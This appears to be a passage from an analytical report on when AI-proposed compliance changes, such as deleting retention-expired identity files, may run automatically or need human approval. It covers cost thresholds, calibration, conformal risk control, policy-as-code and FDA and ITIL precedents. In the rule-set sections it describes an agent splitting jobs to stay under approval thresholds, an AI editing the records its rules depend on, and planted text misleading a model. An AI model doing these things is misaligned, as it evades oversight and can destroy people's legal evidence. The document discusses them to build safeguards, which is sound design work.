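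Such a measure gives most of the benefit of speed when the firm can suspend the source of the harm, such as access to data or a type of transaction, without doing much damage. With the investment policy, the firm could tell advisers to reassess every client before each meeting until the committee agreed on new wording. This would take some time and be stricter than the policy the system proposed.

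Automatic suspension works badly when a rule requires the firm to do something new, such as send a regulator a report by Friday, because there is nothing to suspend. It can also be dangerous when people depend on what is suspended. If a hospital finds its access rules too generous and blocks every doubtful account at once, it might lock out a doctor who is treating a patient.

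## Thresholds that decide which changes need approval

Supporters of human approval accept that it is slow and costly for trivial edits, and most supporters of automatic execution would still have a person decide on dangerous ones. A third position builds on this agreement by having a person review a change before it takes effect only if it is risky enough. The *threshold* is the value of a measure, such as the estimated probability of error, that triggers this review. The Financial Stability Board has called for risk-based triggers, and Pan's column in The Business Times lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as factors to consider.

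Few people would object to this in general. The hard parts are choosing the number and showing that a particular change falls below it.

### When review costs more than it saves

Six quantities decide whether reviewing a change is worth the money:

- p, the chance that the change is wrong
- E, the cost of a wrong change
- R, the cost of a review
- D, the daily cost of leaving the gap open
- t, the number of days the review takes
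- m, the share of wrong changes that reviewers miss

If the firm executes the change without review, its expected cost is pE. If it reviews the change first, it always pays R. When the change is right, which has probability 1 − p, the gap also stays open for t extra days, at a cost of Dt. When the change is wrong, the delay costs nothing, because running it sooner would not have closed the gap properly. But the reviewer may miss the error, which adds an expected loss of pmE. Automatic execution is therefore cheaper when

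pE < R + (1 − p)Dt + pmE

and collecting the terms that contain p gives the break-even probability:

p < (R + Dt) / (E(1 − m) + Dt)

Suppose a review costs $100 and takes four days, an open gap costs $50 a day, and reviewers miss 20% of wrong changes. For a reworded instruction that would cost $5,000 to fix if wrong, review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 300/4,200, or about 7.1%. For a deletion that could cost $500,000, the threshold is about 0.075%, or one wrong change in 1,333. The table adds three variations on these invented figures.

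| Situation | Cost of a wrong change | Reviewers miss | Execute automatically if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | $5,000 | 20% | 7.1% |
| Rule in force | $500,000 | 20% | 0.075% |
| Rule in force, weak reviewers | $5,000 | 80% | 25% |
| Rule not yet in force, so delay costs nothing | $5,000 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Rule not yet in force, so delay costs nothing | $500,000 | 20% | 0.025% |

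In the third row, worse reviewers counterintuitively strengthen the case for automation, because the formula compares automatic execution only with the firm's current review. If 20% of a type of change are wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000, automatic execution costs an average of $1,000 per change, while review by the weak reviewers costs $1,060. Review by people who miss only 20% of errors would cost $460. Automating would therefore save the firm $60 per change, while improving its reviewers to that level would save $600.

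Published versions of this rule are simpler. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the reviewer is always right and that waiting costs nothing, so the threshold is R/E, or 2% in the first example. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, accounts for errors that reviewers miss but not for delay. In both versions the right threshold depends on the costs, so a firm cannot set one confidence level, such as 95%, for every kind of change.

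### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also sometimes reject correct changes. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct changes, and each rejection keeps the gap open for another 30 days at $50 a day, review costs an extra $75 per correct change. That would raise the first threshold from 7.1% to 8.8%.

Harm to other people, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold. A firm that estimates E will naturally start with its own losses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, values an undetected error by the revenue the business loses when customers leave. This is measurable, but it leaves out the harm to anyone who saw the content and stayed. In the retention example, a customer whose evidence the firm deletes may lose her case. If the firm counts only the court's penalty against itself, it will set the threshold too high.

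The formula also treats a one-in-1,333 chance of losing $500,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $375. A large bank might accept that, but a small broker should not if the loss would put it out of business. A misread rule affects every change that depends on it, so even a large firm could suffer many of these losses in the same week.

R and t depend on how many changes go to review, because each one lengthens the queue for the others. Lonkar proposes capping the share of cases sent to review according to the staff available, then looking for a threshold that satisfies both the cap and the limit on errors. If no threshold does, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and Lonkar warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test results.

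*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when reviewers are scarce, priority should depend on both a change's risk and whether the reviewer can do anything about an error. A compliance officer with no access to the hold register adds little by reviewing the deletion job, however risky it is, so the job should go to the legal department. The evidence that this ordering works better is thin. With enough reviewers for 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone nearly tied with ranking by both factors on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by both did better on another measure, under the benchmark's own assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on.

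### Why stated confidence is a poor estimate of p

An AI system can usually attach a confidence score to a proposed change, and the easiest way to estimate p is to subtract that score from 100%. This is valid only if the score is well *calibrated*, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. For example, about 95% of the changes it proposes with 95% confidence should be correct.

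Language models often fall well short of this. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six openly available models on tasks such as extracting names, answering questions and filling in structured records. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while measured error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. The models were most overconfident where they made the most errors. They were smaller and older than the leading models of 2026, so the mismatch may differ in size in a system that a bank would buy today.

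A model's estimate of its own accuracy can also be close on average but far too high or too low in individual conditions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real cases, such as loan applications and hotel bookings, and had each model predict the outcome and then either act on its prediction or escalate to a person. They inferred from the escalation rates how accurate each model estimated itself to be, and the estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. For GPT-5-mini, the average estimate was 80% and the actual accuracy was 78%. But in individual conditions the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. A firm that checked only the average would have trusted the model too much in the conditions where it was overconfident.

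The same experiment is a reason not to let the model choose its own threshold. GPT-5-mini acted on its predictions more often than it escalated once accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. Telling another model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error was four times as bad as an escalation barely helped: it made the optimal choice 62% of the time without this information and 64% with it, rising to 79% when it could also reason at length. Further training raised this to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and the score fell to about 84%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju mostly taught the model arithmetic, which a rule set can do more reliably, though someone still has to supply a sound value for p.

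Calibration also deteriorates when the system starts processing a different kind of rule. During the ComplianceNLP trial, an amendment to the Basel III bank standards introduced conditions nested across several articles, a structure that was rare in the training data. Guo and colleagues report that average confidence on the affected documents dropped to 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall. Their monitoring raised an alert within six hours, and retraining restored performance within 48 hours. They detected three such shifts in four months. The drop in confidence was a useful alarm in this case, but a system can also misinterpret an unfamiliar rule without any drop in confidence to detect.

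The most serious errors may not affect the confidence score. In the retention example, the system could correctly assign 99% confidence to the new period being five years, but no score based on the text of the rule could reflect the forty litigation holds.

Lonkar adds that a firm has to measure confidence for the same unit it makes decisions about. If each deletion had a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a job that deletes 12,000 files would still have about an 11% chance of destroying at least one file the firm should have kept.

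### How many clean changes a firm needs

The firm can instead estimate p by having people check many changes of the same kind. Suppose they check n changes and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 100 checked changes with no errors, the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%, but not that it is zero.

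The firm needs about 42 checked changes with no errors for the reworded instruction, whose threshold is 7.1%. It needs about 4,000 for the deletion, whose threshold is 0.075%, or about 6,300 if one of the checked changes turns out to be wrong.

ComplianceNLP flagged about 310 possible gaps a month. If each led to one change of the same kind, collecting 4,000 changes would take 13 months. If only one change in twenty were a deletion, collecting 4,000 deletions would take more than 21 years. Guo and colleagues expect to update the model every six to eight weeks, so the system would change well before either count was complete. A firm that restarted its count after each update would have only 430 to 570 changes to assess, even if it counted all kinds together. If none of those changes were wrong, the firm could conclude only that the error rate was below about 0.5% to 0.7%.

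The calculation also makes assumptions that favour the firm:

- It treats the changes as independent. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier's template are not separate trials, and 4,000 deletions under one reading of one rule are closer to a single trial repeated.
- It assumes that the people checking find every error. If they miss a fifth of them, the firm needs 5,000 clean changes instead of 4,000.
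- It assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, which a new kind of rule can upset overnight.

For expensive errors, reducing E is usually more practical than proving that p is tiny. If the deletion job moved files to a locked archive for a few months before destroying them, a mistake might cost $5,000 to correct instead of $500,000. The threshold would rise to 7.1%, and the firm could gather enough evidence in weeks. It would first have to check that the new rule allows it to keep the files archived that long.

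### Selective prediction and conformal risk control

Statisticians have studied a similar problem under the name *selective prediction*. A system's output takes effect only if a score passes a cut-off. Otherwise the system abstains, which here means sending the change to a person. A higher cut-off usually means fewer errors among the changes that run, but more work for reviewers. Statisticians have studied how to choose a cut-off that comes with a guarantee.

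*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the main methods, which keeps a system's average loss within a chosen limit. Suppose a firm has 999 past proposals that people have checked for correctness, and it wants no more than 1% of future proposals to be wrong and run automatically. For each possible cut-off, it counts how many of the wrong past proposals would have run, adds one as an allowance for the next proposal, and divides by 1,000. It then chooses the lowest cut-off that keeps the result at or below 1%, which here allows at most nine wrong changes.

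The method doesn't require a calibrated score or a theory of how the model works. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next case stays within the limit under two main conditions. The first, which holds here, is that the loss has a maximum and never increases as the cut-off becomes stricter. The second is that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that the earlier proposals and the next one are equally likely to arrive in any order. With a limit of 0.075%, the firm would need at least 1,333 verified proposals before the method let any change run automatically. This is fewer than the 4,000 calculated earlier because the method guarantees an average over many repetitions, while the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence about the error rate itself.

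The guarantee limits wrong executed changes as a share of all proposals, including those that go to a person. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes this from the error rate among accepted cases. If only 100 of the 999 proposals passed the cut-off and nine of those were wrong, the firm would meet its 1% limit even though 9% of the changes it executed were wrong. The break-even formula applies to executed changes, so the firm needs to know the error rate among those changes.

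Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer separate guarantees for the total harm and the average harm per accepted case. They recommend controlling the total when there is a fixed limit on harm, and the average when only low-risk cases should go through. The average is harder to control because, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains, selecting cases breaks the exchangeability that the original method relies on. The proposals that pass a cut-off are no longer a random sample of all proposals. Bai and Jin use the verified cases to compute a number for each new case, built so that its product with the unknown loss averages no more than one. A large number is therefore evidence that the loss is small. They tested the method on drug discovery, health predictions and language models. It also needs exchangeable data, though they extend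 it to some situations where the mix of cases changes.

Wherever the cut-off is set, making a weak system safe requires sending more of its work to people. Kotte calculates that if a system is wrong on 10% of proposals and the firm wants at most 1% of executed changes to be wrong, at least 9.1% of proposals must go to a person. That minimum assumes a score that ranks every wrong proposal below every right one. In Kotte's tests, the best general-purpose score, which measures how far a model's repeated answers agree, separated good outputs from bad ones at 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 716 combinations of model, task, score and error limit, the best method could certify only 80.

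Exchangeability is the weak point for compliance work, because a new rule by definition does not come from the same pool as the earlier cases. When Kotte set the cut-off on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in did not solve the problem. A more cautious monitor had no violations, but it needed the right answer for every case, including those the system had held back. A firm that sends some changes to reviewers and executes the rest automatically is instead missing the answers for the executed changes, because nobody checks them. It has to audit a sample of those changes to know whether its threshold still works.

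A change in the mix of familiar rules can do similar damage. Suppose a system is wrong on 0.5% of changes under American securities rules and 5.5% under Basel III. If nine in ten changes fall under the securities rules, the overall error rate is 1%. If more banking changes arrive and the split becomes even, the rate rises to 3%, although the system is no worse at either. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that under a mild shift of this sort, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They propose enforcing the limit separately for each group. On one of their two sets of multiple-choice questions, however, every model except Llama met this stricter requirement by answering nothing.

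### Combining triggers

These methods are most useful for frequent changes with moderate stakes, where a firm can collect verified cases and new cases resemble past ones. The firm needs other triggers to send all other changes to human approval. The table applies five such triggers, with invented limits, to two parts of the retention proposal.

| Trigger | Send the change to a person if | New sentence in the schedule | Deletion job |
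|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The score is below the cut-off for this kind of change | Runs | Runs |
| Severity | A wrong change could cost more than $5,000 | Runs | Held |
| Reversibility | Staff could not restore the previous state within a day | Runs | Held |
| People affected | It touches more than 100 customers' records | Runs | Held |
| Novelty | It is the first change under a new or amended rule | Held | Held |

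If confidence were the only trigger, the deletion job would run. Each of the other four triggers would stop it, even if the model had interpreted the rule perfectly. They also depend mostly on facts that ordinary software can look up, such as how many records a job touches and whether a backup exists.

The novelty trigger compensates for the weakness in the statistical guarantees by restricting automatic execution to changes that resemble those the firm has already verified. It also holds the new sentence in the schedule for approval, which is arguably too strict for an edit the firm can withdraw the same day. The firm could exempt wording changes, or require a single review by a lawyer and let later edits based on the same interpretation run automatically.

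Any one of the triggers should be enough to stop a change, because a combined score can be high despite a disqualifying fault. Deleting one customer's file under a familiar rule might get full marks for confidence, severity, people affected and novelty, and none for reversibility. It would average 80% and pass a cut-off of 75%. Lonkar proves that this can happen with any weighted average, and proposes separate limits, each of which a system must meet. Lonkar also proposes grading severity by what the firm uses the information for. A wrong date matters little in a search index but can be legally critical if it sets a filing deadline.

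Using separate triggers sends more changes to reviewers. If each of the five triggers independently held 10% of changes, about 41% of all changes would go to a person. Reviewers would then have less time for each change, which weakens the protection the triggers are meant to provide.

A firm can keep this under control by recording what each trigger achieves. Pan argues in The Business Times that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. Suppose the novelty trigger has sent reviewers 200 wording changes and they found no errors. Even if reviewers miss a fifth of errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.9%, well below the 7.1% threshold, so the firm could reasonably stop sending wording changes for review on novelty alone. The same record would not justify dropping the trigger for deletions. The rule set determines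 how firms write down such triggers and who may alter them.

### ComplianceNLP's staged plan

ComplianceNLP shows how a firm might move from full review to thresholds. Its developers divided the work into four phases, beginning with six months of development and testing away from live operations.

| Phase | Timing | What people review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Trial results from October 2025 to January 2026 | Every output |
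| 3 | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Less on low-severity findings, where the system gains some autonomy |
| 4 | Target of the first quarter of 2027 | Critical and major findings only |

The system already uses triggers besides severity. Analysts must review all Basel III documents, as well as high-severity and critical findings whose obligation refers to three or more other provisions. The second trigger is there because the source text supported only 84.6% of the system's statements for obligations with three or more cross-references, compared with 97.1% for obligations with none. A trigger like this is more trustworthy than a confidence score because anyone can count the cross-references.

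Less evidence supports the move to the third phase. The published plan sets dates for the phases but no error rate that the system must reach first. The results published with it end in January 2026, before the third phase was due to begin. About 9% of the flags in the trial were false. If each false flag had led to a wrong change costing $5,000, that rate would exceed the 7.1% threshold, so even the cheaper kind of change would still need review. Many false flags would probably lead to harmless edits that cost much less, but the trial did not measure this.

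For the later phases, Guo and colleagues plan to audit a random 5% of low-severity outputs. If there were 200 of these a month, analysts would audit ten. After about four months without an error, the firm could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 7.1%. Showing that it was below 0.075% would take 33 years of error-free audits. An audit of this size is therefore adequate for findings where a mistake does little harm, but it is too small to show that serious mistakes are rare.

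Severity, as ComplianceNLP measures it, is also the wrong basis for deciding which changes may run automatically. It describes how serious the gap is, but the break-even formula depends on how much damage a wrong fix would do. For example, keeping old identity documents for two years too long might count as a minor gap, but deleting them could destroy evidence in forty lawsuits. A firm that extended the staged plan from findings to changes would need to rate the risk of each fix separately from the severity of the gap.

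A severity trigger also cannot catch gaps that the system fails to flag. During the trial, the manual process caught 47 gaps that ComplianceNLP missed, of which three were critical and eleven were major. If the firm ends the parallel manual process when it reduces review, it will lose its main way of finding gaps the system misses.

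## Designing the rule set

A trigger works only once someone has written it in a form that software can apply. The safest starting point is a closed list of the kinds of change that may run automatically, with everything else sent to a person. A list of forbidden changes would let through any dangerous change that its writers had not thought of.

### What each rule contains

For every change on the list, the rule set should give:

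- the condition that must be true before the change can run
- the fixed remedy, meaning the exact action the software will take
- the limits on how much it can affect and how fast
- the excluded cases, which always go to a person
- the test that the change must pass
- the owner, a named person who answers for the rule and can suspend it
- the expiry date, after which the rule stops working unless the owner renews it

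A rule's condition should be a fact that software can look up, such as the date a customer left. The AI system's confidence that a file is too old is a poor condition, because the system would in effect be approving its own proposal. Low confidence can still be an extra reason to send a change to a person.

In a fixed remedy, the AI system can fill in blanks but cannot write a new action. AWS's runbook for closing a storage bucket follows this pattern. Each rule also has an expiry date, so if its owner forgets about it, the rule lapses and people review the changes it covered again.

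### A rule set for the retention example

Suppose the firm's lawyers have confirmed the five-year period and staff have updated the schedule. The AI system now searches the firm's records for identity documents kept past that period. The rule set below, with invented limits, lets the system restrict access to these files and queue them for deletion without asking. The system cannot delete anything without a check for litigation holds and a lawyer's approval.

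| | Restrict access | Queue for deletion | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The customer left more than five years ago and the file still exists | The file will reach five years within 30 days | The file is in the queue and has reached five years |
| Fixed remedy | Lock the file so that only the legal department can open it | Add the file to a list, leaving the file itself unchanged | Delete the file and record its number |
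| Limits | 15,000 files a day; access may never become wider | 1,000 files in any 30 days | Batches of 100; 1,000 files in any 30 days |
| Excluded cases | Files in an open complaint or fraud inquiry | Files under litigation hold, or with a longer retention period under another law | The same, checked again before each batch |
| Test | An ordinary staff account can't open the file and a legal account can | A separate query finds the same files | The hold register is less than an hour old and lists none of the files |
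| Person's approval | None | None | A lawyer approves the exact list |
| Owner | Head of records | Head of records | Head of legal |
| Expires after | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Locking can run automatically because an administrator can lift a lock within minutes. Queuing is safer still, and it gives people up to a month to object before the deletion date. The original backlog of 12,000 files exceeds the limits on queuing and deletion, so people would have to plan and approve its deletion as a separate job. This human review is appropriate for the first deletion under a new rule, when a misunderstanding would affect the most files.

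### Policy as code

*Policy as code* means writing rules like these as a program that answers "allow" or "deny" to each request. The firm then manages the program as it would other software, with tests and a record of every version. Kokash and colleagues use a common tool for this, the Open Policy Agent, in their prototype for medical research. One of their example policies starts from "deny" and accepts a hospital only if its location appears on a list. In simplified notation, the deletion rule could look like this:

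```
default: deny

allow deletion of a batch only if
    today is on or before the rule's expiry date
    the batch has 100 files or fewer
    files deleted in the last 30 days + this batch <= 1,000
    for every file:
        type = identity document
        years since the customer left >= 5
        no other law sets a longer retention period
        the file is not in the hold register
        the file is on the list that the lawyer approved
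    the hold register was updated within the last hour
    the lawyer is on the current list of approvers
```

The line about the lawyer's list prevents the system from getting approval for one set of files and then deleting another.

The AI system proposes the files to delete, but this program decides whether the deletion can go ahead. One reason is that language models can be inconsistent. The firm can also run the program on thousands of past cases and see exactly what it would have done. Text in the files can also mislead a model. If a scanned letter in a customer's file contained the sentence "no litigation hold applies to this record", a model might treat that as true, but the program checks only the register.

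The rule set doesn't help if the AI system has another way to delete files, such as an administrator's password. The AI system's account should only be able to submit proposals, and a separate account that only the program controls should carry them out.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) favours a more automatic design for a related task, keeping AI systems themselves compliant. Its Mechanic component edits an AI system's code, data and documentation to correct compliance problems. The output should be ready for automatic deployment, because waiting for a person to test or deploy it would lose some of the speed that makes the approach attractive. This objection hardly applies to fixed rules, which run in a fraction of a second.

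Fixed rules can reject a valid answer because of its wording. In an example from Kokash and colleagues, a hospital that types "Europe" is rejected because the list contains "EU". They suggest having a language model recognise equivalent wordings, which works but lets the model make part of the decision again. For a compliance rule, replacing the free-text box with a menu would usually be better.

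AI can also help write the rules. In the prototype from Kokash and colleagues, it helps write a policy, and the portal then checks the syntax. That check shows the policy will run as a program, but someone who understands the law still has to check that the policy matches it.

### Two cases

If the 12,000 files in the original example were spread evenly over two years, about 500 would reach the five-year limit each month. In a routine month, the AI system finds these 500 and proposes them for deletion. The program confirms each file's type and date in the records system, then compares the list with the hold register and finds two files under hold. It queues the other 498.

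A lawyer receives the list along with the two exclusions. She remembers a customer who threatened last week to sue, adds him to the register and approves the other 497 files for deletion. On the day the deletion is due, the program checks the register again before each batch. Another department put one more file on hold that morning, so the program deletes 496. The four excluded files pass the five-year mark and the program locks them.

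The next month's 500 files include 20 from customers who made large transfers abroad. Suppose a separate law on financial crime requires the firm to keep these customers' identity documents for seven years. The new rule requires deletion after five, with an exception only for court cases, so the firm can't obey both the law and the rule.

The firm's table of retention periods contains the seven-year period, so the program leaves the 20 files out of the queue and notifies the legal department. It locks the files once they reach five years. The AI system could help by collecting the relevant provisions and any official guidance, but a lawyer has to decide which law prevails, perhaps after asking a regulator.

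While she does so, the firm may be breaking the five-year rule. The rule set allows this because a breach is easier to correct than a mistaken deletion. Allowing it is also a legal judgment, which the head of legal should make knowingly when approving the rule set.

If the lawyer concludes that the seven-year law prevails, the firm adds her interpretation to the rule set, with her name and reasons. Similar files then enter the queue at seven years without another inquiry. But the program detected this conflict only because someone had entered the seven-year period in the table. If nobody had, all 20 files would have been on the list for approval, and the lawyer would have been the last person who could notice the conflict.

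### How rule sets fail

**Gaps.** When a case matches no rule, the default of "deny" sends it to a person. It is harder to deal with a rule that does apply but whose wording is wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, point out that tools for enforcing policies on AI agents assume the written policy is complete and correct, so they faithfully enforce a flawed one. In a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, they found three recurring kinds of flaw, each of which could occur in the retention rules:

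- A list of examples looks complete. If the rule covers "identity documents, such as passports and driving licences", the software may ignore residence permits.
- A general rule omits a valid exception. "Delete after five years" leaves out litigation holds.
- The wording ties together two things that should be independent. If the rule protects files "when a customer is suing and has an open account", it exposes every former customer who is suing.

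Choi and colleagues let an agent revise its understanding of the policy using corrections from a trusted developer during testing. This closed up to 82% of the gap between the agent's performance and a human reference. A firm could use the same method to find flaws in a rule before it takes effect by having lawyers mark the program's decisions on difficult cases. The AI system could then draft better wording for a person to approve.

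Two rules can conflict, as when one locks every overdue file and another gives complaints staff access to any file they need. The rule set should state which rule takes priority, usually the one whose result is easier to reverse, and software should check for overlaps whenever someone edits the rule set.

A firm can test every combination of five yes-or-no conditions because there are only 32, but thirty conditions produce more than a billion. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that even checking whether a change to access rules is safe is computationally intractable, meaning the work can grow too fast for any computer to finish. A short rule set is therefore worth having even if it sends more cases to people.

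An agent can get around an approval threshold by splitting a large job into smaller ones. If any job affecting more than 100 customers needs approval, 120 jobs that each delete 100 customers' files could delete all 12,000 without it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that is refused permission for a large job may try a smaller one. The safeguard is to count the total across all related jobs, as the deletion rule does. A limit of 1,000 deletions per calendar month would still allow 2,000 in two days, on the last day of one month and the first of the next. Counting over any 30-day period prevents this.

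A rule's definitions and data sources can become outdated even if the rule stays the same. The firm might define a former customer as someone with no open account, then launch an insurance product that doesn't need an account. The AI system would start proposing to delete the documents of current customers who have only that product. Or the legal department might move its holds to a new register while the program keeps reading the old one, which still works but no longer receives new entries.

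Expiry dates force someone to reread the definitions, but the program could read the wrong register for up to six months before then. To catch this sooner, the firm can add a dummy file and have the legal department put it on hold and release it on alternate days. If the program reads the wrong status, it stops all deletions. Lists of people also go out of date. Kokash and colleagues note that time-limited access has to be kept in line with staffing, so that temporary staff don't keep their access after they leave. The list of lawyers who can approve a deletion also has to be kept current.

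An AI system should not be able to change the rules that limit it, either directly or indirectly. A firm will probably think to protect the rule set itself, but the system could still get around a rule by editing the data that rule uses. For example, it could remove a name from the hold register, change a file's type or alter the date on which a customer left. The system should therefore have only read access to every record the rules depend on. This excludes some otherwise attractive uses, such as letting the same system tidy up customer records.

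### Approving changes to the rule set

One edit to the rule set can affect thousands of later changes, so it needs a stricter procedure than any one of those changes. The AI system may draft the edit, but two people should approve it, one who understands the law and one who understands the software. Neither should configure the AI system or benefit from faster approval.

Before the approvers decide on a change to a rule, the firm can run the old and new versions on the past year's proposals and list every case where the result differs. If someone proposes raising the deletion limit from 1,000 to 2,000, the list might be empty because the firm never reached the old limit. That would suggest the firm doesn't need the increase. If someone proposes a new definition of a former customer, the list might contain 300 people, and the approvers can look at some of their files.

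Edits that only reduce what the AI system may do can follow a quicker process. Any owner should be able to suspend a rule immediately without anyone else's approval, but restoring it should require both approvers. The firm should still check how a suspension affects work in progress. For example, suspending the locking rule would leave newly overdue files open to ordinary staff.

### Predetermined change control plans

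Medical regulators have already had to decide how to approve changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI software regularly. In 2022, Congress removed the need for a new submission when a change is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has already authorised.

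FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain, and FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable
- a protocol for making each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
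- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms and put the new version into use, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the new version can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan did not cover it.

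A change has to follow the protocol as well as be on the list. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the change also needs a new submission. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out, although it can repeat the test if the cause was unrelated to the plan.

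The guidance also addresses a gradual version of the splitting problem. If the test allows each update to lose one percentage point of accuracy from the previous version, ten updates could lose ten points without failing. FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. A firm can likewise compare each new version of a procedure with the last one that a person reviewed in full.

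Plans can include changes that software makes automatically. FDA says it will consider these changes, but notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure.

Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024, or 16.7%. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that a later study by Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers don't use them. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, did use one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal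 Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, on test data from patients whose records hadn't been used to train it.

Much of this carries over to compliance procedures, including the short list, the pass marks set in advance and the rule that a failed change does not go ahead. The requirement for altering the plan itself also carries over: FDA expects that a manufacturer will generally need a new submission to do so. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn, under which changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications (*Update Opacity*, 2026).

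Three differences limit the comparison. An outside regulator reviews a device plan, while a firm usually approves its own rule set, so it has to arrange some independent review internally. A manufacturer can test a retrained model on patients whose diagnosis is known, but a firm rarely has a set of rewritten procedures with known right answers. The manufacturer also knows which changes it wants to make, whereas a compliance team often has to respond to an unforeseen rule.

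The last difference is smaller when the form of the change is predictable. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, a repost of a draft covering medical devices more generally, includes plans for updating a laboratory test's labelling when the criteria for interpreting its results change. These criteria, which determine whether a drug is likely to work against a microbe, come from outside the manufacturer. The manufacturer can't know the next value, but it knows where the value will go and how to test the result. A change to a retention period is predictable in the same way, but a new duty to interview customers is not.

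FDA's guidance does not settle how far to trust an AI system that selects the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that judge other AI systems. The paper proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge selects. In a compliance rule set, the required test should therefore not come from the model that proposed the change. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that neither the American nor the European approach explicitly calls for developers to estimate how often future versions will fail. A firm could require that estimate in its own rule set.

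### Standard changes in IT

IT departments have a simpler form of advance approval. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines *standard changes* as low-risk, well understood and fully documented changes that staff can make without seeking approval each time, such as replacing a failed disk with an identical one. Normal changes need individual assessment and approval, while emergency changes follow a faster route.

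The advance approval applies to a particular procedure. When staff first propose it, the organisation assesses the risks as thoroughly as for a normal change. It doesn't repeat the assessment for each use, but it does if someone alters the steps. Many organisations also want a record of successful uses before they grant standard status, and withdraw that status if the change causes an incident.

This is closer to a compliance team's daily work than a device plan, because it needs no regulator and covers small, repetitive jobs. Locking overdue files would qualify easily. Changing a retention period in the records system might qualify if the setting no longer triggered the deletion job, but deciding the new period would not.

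The monthly deletion is a borderline case. The steps are the same every time, but each list of 500 files covers different customers, so the risk depends on who is suing the firm that month. A disk replacement varies less because the new disk behaves like the old one. Moving the files to a locked archive first, if the law allows it, would bring deletion closer to a standard change.

Approving a standard change in advance relies on people following the documented steps, but a technician at Knight Capital missed one during a routine installation. A firm that approves changes this way therefore needs software that confirms each step before the change goes live and blocks the change if a step is missing.

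## How accurate AI systems are at finding gaps and proposing fixes

A rule set limits the damage a wrong change can do, but a firm still needs to know how often its AI system is wrong. To propose a change, the system must find a gap, choose a remedy, and write a change that carries out the remedy correctly. Most published accuracy figures cover only finding gaps.

In the retention example, the system found a real gap and chose a reasonable remedy, but the change it wrote was wrong because the deletion job included the forty files under litigation hold. This result would count as a success in a study that measured only gap-finding.

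Errors accumulate across the tasks. If a system got each task right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 14% of its changes would be wrong. To stay below the 7.1% break-even point for a reworded instruction, it would have to get each task right about 97.6% of the time.

### How ComplianceNLP finds a gap

The most detailed evidence on finding gaps comes from ComplianceNLP, a system Guo and colleagues built from two language models. One, a small model called LEGAL-BERT that was trained on legal text, extracts the obligation from each new provision.

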